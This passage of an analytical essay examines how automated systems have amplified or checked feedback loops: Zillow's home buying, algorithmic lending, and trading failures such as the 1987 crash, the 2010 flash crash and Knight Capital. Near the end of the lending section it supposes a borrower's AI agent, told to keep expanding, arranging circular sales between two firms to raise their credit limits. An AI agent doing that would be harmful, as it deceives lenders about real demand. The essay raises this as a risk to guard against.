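Much of the detail comes from a shareholder lawsuit, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022). These are allegations, not findings. An owner who liked the Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of a home's value, could ask for an offer. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate. Other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, before Zillow made its offer. In February 2021 the company began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets,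 without a pricing expert.

Rich Barton, the chief executive, had set a target of 5,000 homes a month by 2024. In early 2021 house prices were rising faster than Zillow's models predicted, so its offers were too low and it missed its buying targets. In June it announced an upgrade that made the Zestimate react faster to market trends. It also started a programme, Project Ketchup, in which managers raised offers above the price suggested by the algorithm and the analysts. They added as much as 7%, according to the shareholders' account in the same court's 2024 order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group*, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

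Project Ketchup also cut what Zillow paid contractors for renovations. Many of them turned its jobs down, and unfinished homes piled up.

Meanwhile the market cooled. Sales of homes priced below $250,000 were flat year over year in May but down 23% by September, according to Fortune (2021). Zillow kept buying homes, acquiring 9,680 in the third quarter while selling 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported.

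On 18 October 2021, Zillow confirmed that it would make no new offers on homes that year, and blamed a shortage of workers and a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later it closed the business and announced that it would cut a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it was already under contract to buy.

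#### What stopped the buying

The pricing software could in principle have stopped it, but did not. As prices weaken, a model should forecast lower resale values and make lower offers, which fewer owners accept. But if the forecast lags behind the market, more owners can end up accepting. Suppose a home was worth $300,000 in spring, and in September the software still offers that much while other buyers would pay only $285,000. The owner is now more eager to accept the software's offer. Falling demand then brings the automated buyer more homes until its forecast catches up, which turns a balancing loop into a reinforcing one. Nobody has shown how many of Zillow's purchases happened this way, but any buyer that bases its offers on an outdated estimate runs the same risk.

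Zillow still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments at the end of September, so lack of money didn't stop its home buying either. But its executives worried about how much more the business would need, and ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* gives this as one of the two reasons for the closure. Barton, anticipating a constraint that Zillow had not yet reached, said that carrying on might put the whole company at risk.

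Zillow's managers eventually decided to stop the buying. They were responding to the consequences of weak demand, first a backlog they could not work through and then losses, rather than to weak demand in the forecasts. They therefore acted late, after a quarter in which Zillow bought more than three homes for every one it sold.

#### Whether people caused the failure

Zillow's shareholders allege that the algorithm's offers in early 2021 were too low to meet Barton's growth target, so managers added several per cent to each offer. If this is true, the algorithm had been limiting Zillow's purchases until managers overrode it, and the case is a warning about growth targets rather than about the algorithm.

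Zillow disputes this. In its 2026 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Zillow Group said that the manual adjustments were a way to make the algorithm's prices more accurate, and that it closed the business because it could not predict prices well enough. The two accounts are partly compatible. Raising the offers may well have been reasonable in spring, when the models were underestimating price growth, but a mistake by late summer. Unless managers knowingly overpaid to reach the target, Zillow's own forecasts must also have been wrong for it to pay more than it could recover.

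The courts will probably never decide between them, because Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the lawsuit (Bishop 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). A judge still has to approve the deal.

Even if the growth target was mainly to blame, the case is relevant to AI agents, because an owner can give an agent the same target. An agent told to buy 5,000 homes a month, and free to set its own prices, would also raise its offers when too few homeowners accepted. It could do so in every city on the same day, without leaving a record of the decision as Project Ketchup did. Barton could abandon his target once the losses were clear, but an agent could do that only if its instructions allowed it.

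## Automated lending

An agent that buys with borrowed money has to stop when its lender refuses to lend more, even if its instructions are to continue. For firms without a cash pile like Zillow's, that refusal is probably the most dependable brake by constraint. But lenders automated many of their decisions long before AI agents existed, so whether the refusal comes in time depends partly on how their software responds to a weakening economy. Lending also affects demand, because a household that can't get a car loan doesn't buy the car.

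### From an application to a loan

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how Americans usually get a car loan. The dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders at once, with details of income, housing costs and the car. Each lender gets the buyer's credit report and feeds it into a scoring model. The lender then uses the score and the terms of the deal to assign the buyer to a risk tier, which determines the price of the loan. Lenders call this process underwriting.

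The decision to lend rests on a fairly simple sum. Suppose a lender advances 100 for a year at 12% interest. The money costs the lender 4 and handling the loan costs 1, so it needs 105 back on average. A borrower who repays returns 112. One who defaults, meaning fails to repay, leaves only the collateral, the property pledged against the loan, which the lender can sell for 40. The lender breaks even when

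112 × (1 − chance of default) + 40 × chance of default = 105

which puts the cut-off at a 9.7% chance of default. The cut-off moves with the economy.

| What changes | Highest acceptable chance of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.7% |
| The lender's money costs 7 instead of 4 | 5.6% |
| The collateral sells for 20 instead of 40 | 7.6% |
| Both | 4.3% |

An applicant with a 9% chance of default gets the loan only in the first row, although nothing about the applicant has changed. The lender could charge more instead of refusing. If the lender's funding costs 7%, a rate of 14.7% would cover the risk, provided the higher payments didn't cause more defaults.

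The lender also limits the size of the loan, often to a share of the collateral's value. A firm with a building worth 100 might be able to borrow 70. If the building's value falls to 80, the limit falls to 56, and a firm that had borrowed the full amount is 14 over it. Finally, the lender has to fund the loan, either with money from its depositors or by selling the loan to investors.

### Why good years loosen lending

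When lenders lend more, their customers spend more, which raises other people's incomes and the prices of houses and other collateral. Defaults fall, because people with rising incomes can keep up their payments and those in trouble can sell their house for more than they owe. A model retrained on data from those years produces lower estimates of default, so the lender approves more people. This reinforcing loop reverses in a slump, but with a delay, because the model at first still reflects the years of low defaults.

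Suppose a lender predicts defaults among one group of borrowers by averaging the group's default rate over the last three years, and lends if the result is below 9.7%. The group's default rate is 6% in each of three boom years, 18% in a slump and 9% in every year after.

| Year | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 6% | 18% | Lend |
| One year later | 10% | 9% | Refuse |
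| Two years later | 11% | 9% | Refuse |
| Three years later | 12% | 9% | Refuse |
| Four years later | 9% | 9% | Lend |

The lender makes loans in the one year when it should have refused, then refuses for three years when it could have made a small profit. If other lenders do the same, their refusals hold down incomes and house prices, so actual defaults would probably stay above 9% for a while. Averaging over a single year would end the refusals sooner, but the lender would then loosen its standards faster in a boom.

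This timing is bad for the demand brake. Credit is easiest while firms are over-building, and it becomes scarce after demand has already fallen.

Human loan officers also loosen their standards in good years, so the loop existed long before automated lending. Economists call the part that works through collateral the financial accelerator. *Data vs collateral* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a 40% fall in collateral values would make almost a quarter of loans unprofitable. Automation might change how strongly and quickly lending responds to collateral, and how many lenders respond in the same way.

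### Mortgages in the 1990s

American mortgage lending has the longest record of automated lending. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes how underwriters used to apply fixed limits, such as a maximum share of income for the monthly payment, and relied on experience in marginal cases. In the early 1990s, some lenders tried to program computers to reproduce the underwriters' reasoning. This approach failed, partly because nobody had checked whether the reasoning was sound.

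Statistical models of default did much better. Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, compared them with human underwriters after it bought about 1,000 loans that looked too risky. Staff scored 700 of the loans in a few hours with a one-page worksheet based on such a model, while the underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method approved about half. Over the next three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. The loans the underwriters had rejected performed about as well as the ones they had approved.

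The worksheet added up points for risk, and a borrower passed with 15 or fewer. A borrower with a 10% deposit whose debt payments took more than half of her income got 30 points, but her excellent credit score took off 16, so she passed with 14. A borrower with much lower payments but a mediocre credit score got 17 and failed. The worksheet's entries concern the borrower and the loan, so the state of the economy affects the result only indirectly. In a housing boom, for example, a loan for 90% of a house's price looks equally safe whether or not the price is inflated.

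Freddie Mac then lent more freely as its confidence in the software grew. Its 1995 model would have accepted 44.8% of the test loans, and those fell seriously behind on payments at about a fifth of the average rate. The 2000 model would have accepted more than 87%, and those fell seriously behind at 0.7 times the average rate. If the later model accepted everything the earlier one had, the loans it added were about 1.2 times as likely as the average to fall seriously behind. Freddie Mac was using better predictions to take more risk, which may well have been profitable. But these comparisons with the average only rank borrowers by risk and don't show how many will default in a slump.

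The models also gave little weight to the share of income that went to loan payments, so people could borrow more relative to their income. Foote and colleagues find this effect in loan data from the 1990s, especially in the gains in home ownership among young graduates, whose incomes were likely to rise. They don't think it caused the housing boom of the 2000s, when mortgages grew by similar proportions at every income level. That pattern suggests that borrowers and lenders both expected house prices to keep rising. An earlier version of the paper, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018), adds that the technology may have helped the boom grow by making it easier to act on that expectation.

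*Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) finds a larger and earlier effect on prices. It compares the first two automated mortgage systems. Freddie Mac's used new statistical rules from the start, while Fannie Mae's at first only automated the old manual rules. Lenders that adopted Freddie Mac's system made 18% more loans that were large relative to income. Where those lenders had a market share 3.6 percentage points higher, house prices grew an extra 1.5 percentage points between 1993 and 1997. Automating the old rules had little effect on prices.

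Their estimates imply that, across the whole country, the new rules accounted for more than half of the growth in house prices from 1993 to 2002. This calculation is rough because it assumes that later adopters had the same effect as early ones. The local comparison is more convincing, and it supports the first half of the reinforcing loop, in which easier lending raises the value of collateral. The evidence here is weaker for the second half, in which good years loosen the models' lending standards, because Freddie Mac's models were also becoming more accurate.

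### Car loans, before and during a shock

The mortgage worksheet outperformed human underwriters on loans that people had already approved. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) has a cleaner comparison. Starting in 2013, one of America's ten largest car lenders randomly assigned each application to an automated system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, on a base of roughly 24%. Their interest rates were also about 0.4 points higher.

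Part of the difference came from human underwriters working around a rule. The lender required special approval and a higher interest rate when a loan to a risky borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters were competing with other lenders for the dealers' business, and the loans they approved just below that limit went to riskier borrowers and carried lower rates. After three years, automated loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than human-approved ones. Software has no incentive to win the deal, which is an advantage for a firm that wants its credit limits to hold.

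These were stable years, however. Khoei studied what changed when the pandemic arrived in 2020. Many car lenders automate more decisions above a certain credit score, so she compared borrowers just above and just below those thresholds. Before the pandemic, automated and human-approved loans had about the same default rates. Once it began, the automated loans did worse. Human underwriters had begun to approve smaller loans, over shorter periods, for a smaller share of the car's value. Khoei suggests that they also anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries and distrusted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated.

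Higher interest rates on the automated loans may explain some of the extra defaults. But lenders that had automated everything also did worse than lenders that used both automation and human underwriters, particularly with poorer borrowers. During the pandemic, the mixed lenders sent slightly more applications to people, but a shortage of underwriters limited the increase. Other firms that keep a few experts for emergencies may face the same shortage.

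Small-business lenders reacted more sharply. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) uses daily records from a platform that connects American small businesses with online lenders. In March 2020, applications more than doubled and the applicants' credit quality improved, yet by the end of the month loan offers had fallen to less than a tenth of their peak. Until then, loan terms had barely depended on a business's exposure to the pandemic. The lenders seem to have kept using their old models until they realised the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending.

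An earlier version, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2022), puts more weight on the lenders' own shrinking funding. The explanations are compatible, since investors who distrust a lender's model have a good reason to stop financing that lender. In either case, credit stayed easy to get after conditions had changed and then disappeared within weeks, even for businesses that could have repaid.

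### Credit that follows sales

A lender that knows enough about a borrower may not need collateral. MYbank, an online bank in China belonging to the technology company Ant Group, lends to small firms without collateral. A firm applies in three minutes, and software decides in one second without human involvement. The bank's data include payments that the firm's customers make through Ant's app, Alipay.

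Gambacorta and colleagues compared MYbank's loans with ordinary bank loans, using monthly records on more than 2 million Chinese firms from 2017 to early 2019. The size of MYbank's loans was only weakly related to house prices. Where house prices were 10% higher, secured bank loans were about 5% larger, unsecured bank loans about 2% larger and MYbank's loans about 1% larger. After the researchers controlled for other differences between firms and cities, the link disappeared for MYbank but remained for ordinary banks.

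MYbank's lending followed sales more closely. Among firms that traded on the e-commerce sites of Ant's affiliate Alibaba, 10% more sales went with about 4% more credit. Among shops and restaurants that only took payments through the app, the same increase in sales went with about 1% more credit, probably because Ant knew less about them.

Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that such lending could weaken the financial accelerator, since a fall in house prices would no longer reduce a shopkeeper's credit. That seems right, but such lending also ties credit more tightly to demand. When an online seller's customers buy less, its credit shrinks too, possibly within the month, so it orders less from its suppliers. If those suppliers borrow from the same kind of lender, their credit shrinks as well. Tying credit to sales restrains a single firm that is expanding too fast, but it could deepen a general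 fall in sales.

It is hard to say how strong that loop would be, because the study covers a period without a slump and the median MYbank loan was under $1,000. Two of the study's authors worked for Ant, though they report that the company had no influence on the content. Khoei cites a Chinese study by Bao and Huang that covers the pandemic. In the following six months, late payments rose substantially on loans from financial technology firms but stayed stable on bank loans. The financial technology firms may not have tracked their borrowers' sales as MYbank does, so this is only indirect evidence about credit that follows sales.

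### Upstart in 2022

Whoever supplies the money can also overrule a lending model. The American company Upstart uses AI to assess people for personal loans. Banks and credit unions keep some of the loans, and institutional investors buy others. In 2021 Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator.

Government payments and lower spending during the pandemic cut defaults on Upstart's loans by about half, according to Upstart (2022). When the payments stopped, defaults returned to their old level or higher. Upstart expected five of the 17 quarterly batches of loans that investors had bought since 2018 to earn less than their target. It maintained that its models still separated good borrowers from bad ones. That may be true, but investors' returns also depend on the total number of defaults.

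Interest rates rose in 2022, and several banks and investors paused or reduced their lending through Upstart. In August, chief executive Dave Girouard complained that their reactions were often "binary" and called the shortage of funding the main cause of the company's falling revenue. By November, Upstart was approving about 40% fewer applicants than a year earlier, at interest rates about 8 percentage points higher. According to Upstart, Girouard now described shrinking volume as "a feature of our platform, not a bug". He attributed the decline to higher expected losses, cautious lenders and investors who wanted higher returns, but didn't say how much each contributed.

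Lending through Upstart was 62% lower in the fourth quarter of 2022 than a year before (Upstart, 2023). It fell again in 2023, to $4.6 billion for the year, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Automated Credit Origination Process Draws ‘Best Borrowers’*.

Meanwhile, Upstart put more of its own money into loans, though this could replace only a small part of the missing funding. It argued that it understood its models better than anyone and that lending was unusually profitable. The loans on its books grew from $252 million to just over $1 billion during 2022, while its cash fell by more than half. Fair-value and other adjustments cost it $160 million that year.

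Upstart's software helped reduce lending, but people decided how pessimistic it should be. Girouard said the company had chosen to assume that the worst was still to come. Upstart also developed a monthly index that estimates how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults among the same kinds of borrower. Such an index could shorten the delay in the three-year average above if lenders trust it enough to act on it.

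### When lenders share a model

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse a tenth of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, one creditworthy applicant in a thousand is refused by all three, but if they all use the same model, one in ten is. The same arithmetic applies to bad loans that all three approve.

Most American mortgage lending relies on three shared automated systems. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, in 2023 lenders ran more than 80% of loans to people buying a single-family home to live in through Fannie Mae's system, Freddie Mac's, or the scorecard of the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages. When one of these systems changes its rules, thousands of loan decisions change together. Sharing systems also makes it easier for the authorities to intervene. The three organisations could tighten lending across most of the market in a boom, or keep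 it open in a slump, if they recognised the danger in time.

Automation can therefore weaken the collateral loop and still make lenders' errors more alike. MYbank may be an example of both. Its credit didn't follow house prices, but one company's methods determined the credit of millions of small firms. The evidence that automated lenders can fail together is stronger than the evidence that they would be steadier in a slump, because the pandemic tested whether they fail together, while the Chinese data contain no slump. But the pandemic was an unusual test, because governments closed businesses and then paid people to stay at home, which was new to loan officers and absent from the models' training data.

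### How far lenders have delegated

Lenders have automated small, standard loans the most. Upstart fully automated the process for 75% of its loans in late 2022, and MYbank's process needed no human involvement. Khoei shows that car lenders vary widely in how much they automate, and mortgage lenders usually combine an automated decision with human checks. The Financial Stability Board found that banks use their own approval models mostly for credit cards and car loans. European law restricts fully automated credit decisions. A model may therefore reject a household's application for a car loan, while decisions about the borrowing that pays for data centres still depend mainly on people.

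The systems in these studies are statistical models, not language models or agents. A language model could read a borrower's accounts, follow industry news and request missing documents, which might supply some of the judgement that helped human underwriters in 2020. It might also repeat the approach that failed in the early 1990s, which imitated loan officers' reasoning without testing whether that reasoning predicted defaults. If the model extrapolated recent trends, as Chen, Green and colleagues found language models doing with share returns, it would lend too much in a boom and too little afterwards.

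Borrowers' agents could cause a different problem. A lender that bases credit on recorded sales gives borrowers a reason to record more, and two firms can do that by buying from each other. An agent told to keep expanding might find this arrangement without intending fraud, and the lender's model would raise both firms' credit limits even though no outside customer had bought anything more.

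## What trading algorithms have shown

A bad trading rule can do its damage within an hour, while a lender may need a year or more to learn that its software approved the wrong borrowers. Exchanges also keep a record of every trade. Programs have traded in financial markets since the 1980s, and investigators have reconstructed four of their failures in detail. These programs followed fixed rules and did not use language models, and each failure came from something the rules left out.

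| Year | What the program or fund responded to | What it did | Why the problem grew | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Falling share prices | Sold | Its sales lowered prices further | Emergency credit, trading halts and company share purchases |
| 2007 | Losses on its positions | Closed them | Similar funds then lost money too | Probably the end of forced selling |
| 2010 | Trading volume | Sold 9% of it | Volume rose as prices fell | A five-second pause |
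| 2012 | Customers' orders | Sent orders to exchanges | It didn't register that it had filled them | Staff, after 45 minutes |

### October 1987: selling because prices fell

Portfolio insurance was a strategy that let large investors, such as pension funds, limit their losses. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) explains that computer models calculated how much a fund should hold in shares and in cash at each price level, with fewer shares at lower prices.

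In a simple version, a fund worth 100 is meant never to drop below 80, so it holds three times the difference, 60, in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth 54 and the whole fund 94. Three times the new difference is 42, so it sells 12, more than a fifth of its remaining shares. If such selling pushes prices down another 5%, it has to sell about 4 more. The rule protects one fund well enough, but when many funds follow it, each fund's sales lower prices and trigger more sales by the others, creating a reinforcing loop. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this concern a week before the crash.

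The insurers mostly sold futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were cheaper to trade than the shares. Futures prices then dropped below the value of the shares. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which pushed down share prices on the New York Stock Exchange. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), published by the Boston Fed, calls this explanation the "Cascade Theory" and describes it as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash.

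On Monday 19 October the S&P 500 fell about 20% and its futures 29%. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of that day's futures sales, excluding sales by market makers, the firms that routinely buy from sellers and sell to buyers. Regulators disagreed about how much this mattered. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, thought portfolio insurance had concentrated and sped up the selling, but the acting head of the CFTC, the futures regulator, said actual trading patterns didn't fit the cascade explanation. Carlson notes that many other institutions also sold heavily, some of them to get ahead of the insurers. Many investors told the economist Robert Shiller that they had reacted more to the falling prices than to any news, so they were creating much the same feedback loop without a program. Portfolio insurance probably made the crash worse, but the evidence doesn't show that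 the crash would have been mild without it.

No automatic rule halted trading that day. When the head of the SEC mentioned a possible temporary halt, traders reportedly sold faster for fear of being unable to sell later. Around midday on Tuesday, the exchanges suspended futures trading. Shares began to rebound, then fell again once futures reopened. A lasting recovery came that afternoon, as companies announced they would buy back their own shares.

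Futures traders must deposit more cash when their positions lose value, and these margin calls were about ten times their usual size that Monday. The Federal Reserve promised to supply cash and pressed New York banks to keep lending to securities firms. A shortage of cash would have done little to slow the selling, because although a manufacturer that runs out of cash stops buying machines, an investor that can't meet a margin call has to sell, and others who might have bought can't.

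### August 2007: similar funds, similar losses

A fund can lose money this way even when the overall market is calm. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer made unprecedented losses. These funds bought shares that their models rated cheap and bet against those that looked expensive, so a general rise or fall in the market should have affected them little.

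Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that one large fund or bank trading desk had to quickly close out a portfolio of shares it owned and bets against other shares, possibly to meet a margin call. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of those they had bet against. The other funds lost money and had to cut their positions as well.

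Borrowing makes this loop stronger. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money and may hold positions worth up to eight times that. It owns $40 million of shares and has bet against another $40 million. If both sides move 2% the wrong way, it loses $1.6 million. The remaining $8.4 million supports only $67.2 million of positions, so the fund has to close nearly $13 million, or 16% of its portfolio. Those trades cause losses for the next fund.

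Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, so they simulated typical strategies on historical prices and inferred what the funds had done. A later version of the paper (Khandani and Lo, 2011) identifies a brief round of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until 1 pm. Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which lost heavily that week but made money before and after. They take this as a sign that firms that would normally have bought suddenly withdrew their money, starting on 8 August.

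Similar models had led the funds to similar holdings, so this could happen without any fund copying another. Their shared weakness showed only when one of them had to sell. The episode is the best evidence so far for the Bundesbank's concern about treasury agents, although people at these funds probably made some of the decisions to sell.

### May 2010: selling without regard to price

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the joint CFTC and SEC report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

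Volume is normally a reasonable guide to how much selling a market can absorb, but it includes trades by people who don't want to keep what they buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 9% of that number, or 900. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume triples, it sells 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived.

In 13 minutes, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. The pause gave buyers time to respond, although the algorithm's rule hadn't changed. The price steadied and almost fully recovered within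 23 minutes.

However, it covered only the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, traders made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some of these trades took place while the futures were already recovering.

Many people blamed the fall on high-frequency traders, whose computers trade constantly and hold few contracts for long. Kirilenko and colleagues examined records from over 15,000 accounts and classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. The relationship between their holdings and prices did not change significantly during the fall.

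This makes it unlikely that they started the crash, but it doesn't clear them completely. Shortly before the pause, they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, just as prices dropped sharply again. On ordinary days they accounted for about a third of trading in these futures, so other traders may have expected more help from them than they gave.

Some also dispute the official account of the big seller. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller's algorithm never placed orders designed to execute at once. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the algorithm's sell orders were of this kind. The official report relied partly on an early version of Kirilenko's analysis, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

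### August 2012: orders that never counted as filled

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure of a router, a program that the broker Knight Capital used to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Before a new trading scheme opened on 1 August 2012, a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code was meant to stop once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted how much had been filled and never retested the rest.

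When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it sent out smaller orders nonstop. Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

The missing count would have completed a balancing loop, with each completed trade reducing what remained to buy or sell. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received this information. A purchasing agent given a budget but no sales figures lacks similar feedback.

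Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after trading began. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

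### Limits that can block an order

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it.

The SEC had already prohibited this arrangement. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid a $12 million penalty.

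Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had listed its controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if the router went wrong. A company could easily make the same mistake when reviewing the spending limits on a purchasing agent.

If Knight had connected its limit to the router, the episode would probably have ended within moments. Such checks would have done much less in 1987 or 2010, because the sellers intended those sales and could afford them. A broker checking one client's orders can't see that fifty other clients are selling for the same reason, so limiting that kind of selling takes a rule for the whole market.

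### Whether pauses calm a market

The United States responded to the 1987 crash by introducing market-wide circuit breakers, preset rules that halt trading after a large fall. Under the current rules, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, halts again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that the breakers were triggered only once before 2020, in 1997, and then four times in ten days in March 2020.

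The 1987 rumour about a halt points to a weakness in this idea. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models it mathematically. Investors can't sell during a halt, so some sell beforehand to avoid the risk of whatever happens in the meantime. Their selling pushes prices towards the threshold and gives others a reason to sell, which economists call the magnet effect. Data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 fit the model, with volatility rising at an accelerating rate as prices neared a threshold.

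China's circuit breaker is the clearest failure. China introduced it in January 2016 with a threshold of only 5%, the market hit that threshold on two of the first four days, and the breaker was quickly abolished. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts did not stabilise the market and that they delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

Studies of the American halts in March 2020 are more favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that trading was more volatile and more expensive just after markets reopened, but that investors also bought more of the worst-hit shares. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the stock exchanges' trade body, finds that prices steadied after the halts and that traders held back beforehand instead of rushing to sell, though the exchanges have an interest in that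 conclusion. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold for a halt, but also quoted the New York exchange's finding that the market mostly stabilised afterwards on three of the four days.

None of these studies can observe the same day without a circuit breaker, but a pause seems most useful when something mechanical has pushed prices away from what buyers would willingly pay, as in 2010. In 2020 the pandemic gave investors a real reason to sell, and Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts.

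South Korea halted stock trading repeatedly in 2026. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes after an 8% fall, and it can also briefly restrict program trading (a "sidecar"). Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the exchange used both on 28 July, with the main index at about 6,212. The next day the market fell by more than 8% again, as investors doubted that technology companies' AI spending would pay off. This triggered at least the eighth halt of the year, going by The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). A Korean news report, *美 CPI 쇼크에 '휘청'⋯코스피·코스닥 나란히 '서킷 브레이커'* (성, 2026), describes another halt on 15 October at about 5,528, 11% lower than on 28 July. A 20-minute halt gives buyers time to return, but it can't resolve doubts about whether data centres will make money.

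### Algorithms on ordinary days

These cases are a biased sample, because people rarely investigate days when the programs worked. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange that made algorithmic trading easier for some shares before others. For large companies, more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, a cost to anyone who trades. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders on the Nasdaq exchange generally traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors.

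Faster traders can also profit from slower ones, so not every gain in speed benefits investors. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders made about 34% of all purchases at sellers' quoted prices, but 58% of the last purchases before those prices rose. Such buying makes prices reflect news sooner, partly at the expense of sellers who hadn't yet updated their offers.

### From share prices to factories

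Share prices can improve or distort investment in plant and equipment, depending on how accurate they are. A company that needs to raise $100 must sell 10 shares at $10 each but 20 at $5, so a lower price leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business. Managers may also learn from the share price what outsiders think about future demand.

Share prices seem to have only a modest effect on most firms' investment. *The Stock Market and Investment* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) found that they explained little of a firm's investment after accounting for its sales and cash flow. But *When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) found that investment followed share prices almost three times as strongly among the firms most dependent on selling shares as among the least dependent. This fits what happened in late 2026, when the largest technology companies kept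 building despite falling share prices, while forecasters cut their expectations for firms that relied on outside money.

Managers can also mistake a price fall caused by forced selling for information about business prospects. In *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment*, Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2019) studied falls in share prices that happened only because mutual funds had to raise cash, and found that companies invested less when their competitors' shares fell this way. A loop like the one in August 2007 could therefore lead companies to build fewer factories if it kept prices low for long enough. Twenty minutes is too short, because prices recover before a board meets to decide whether to cancel a plant. American business investment grew even in the year after the 1987 crash.

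If an AI agent orders the plant directly, its mistake can affect investment without first moving share prices. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, because other investors were willing to buy those shares at a small discount. A firm can't reverse the construction of a data centre, and a half-finished one is worth little to anyone else. In the accelerator example, a firm that owned 200 of capital but could use only 170 would have to stop buying capital for about a year and a half while wear removed the surplus.

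However, construction is slow enough to allow checks that would take too long in trading. Holding an order for a week adds little delay to a two-year project, as long as the check comes before the firm signs the contract. Pre-trade checks therefore suit construction well, but circuit breakers suit it poorly because a half-built factory has no market price to trigger one. The firm would have to choose another signal, such as its own sales or the share of its existing capacity in use. Total industry sales would be a poor signal because, like trading volume in 2010, they can rise without any new outside customer.

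## How AI models behave as investors

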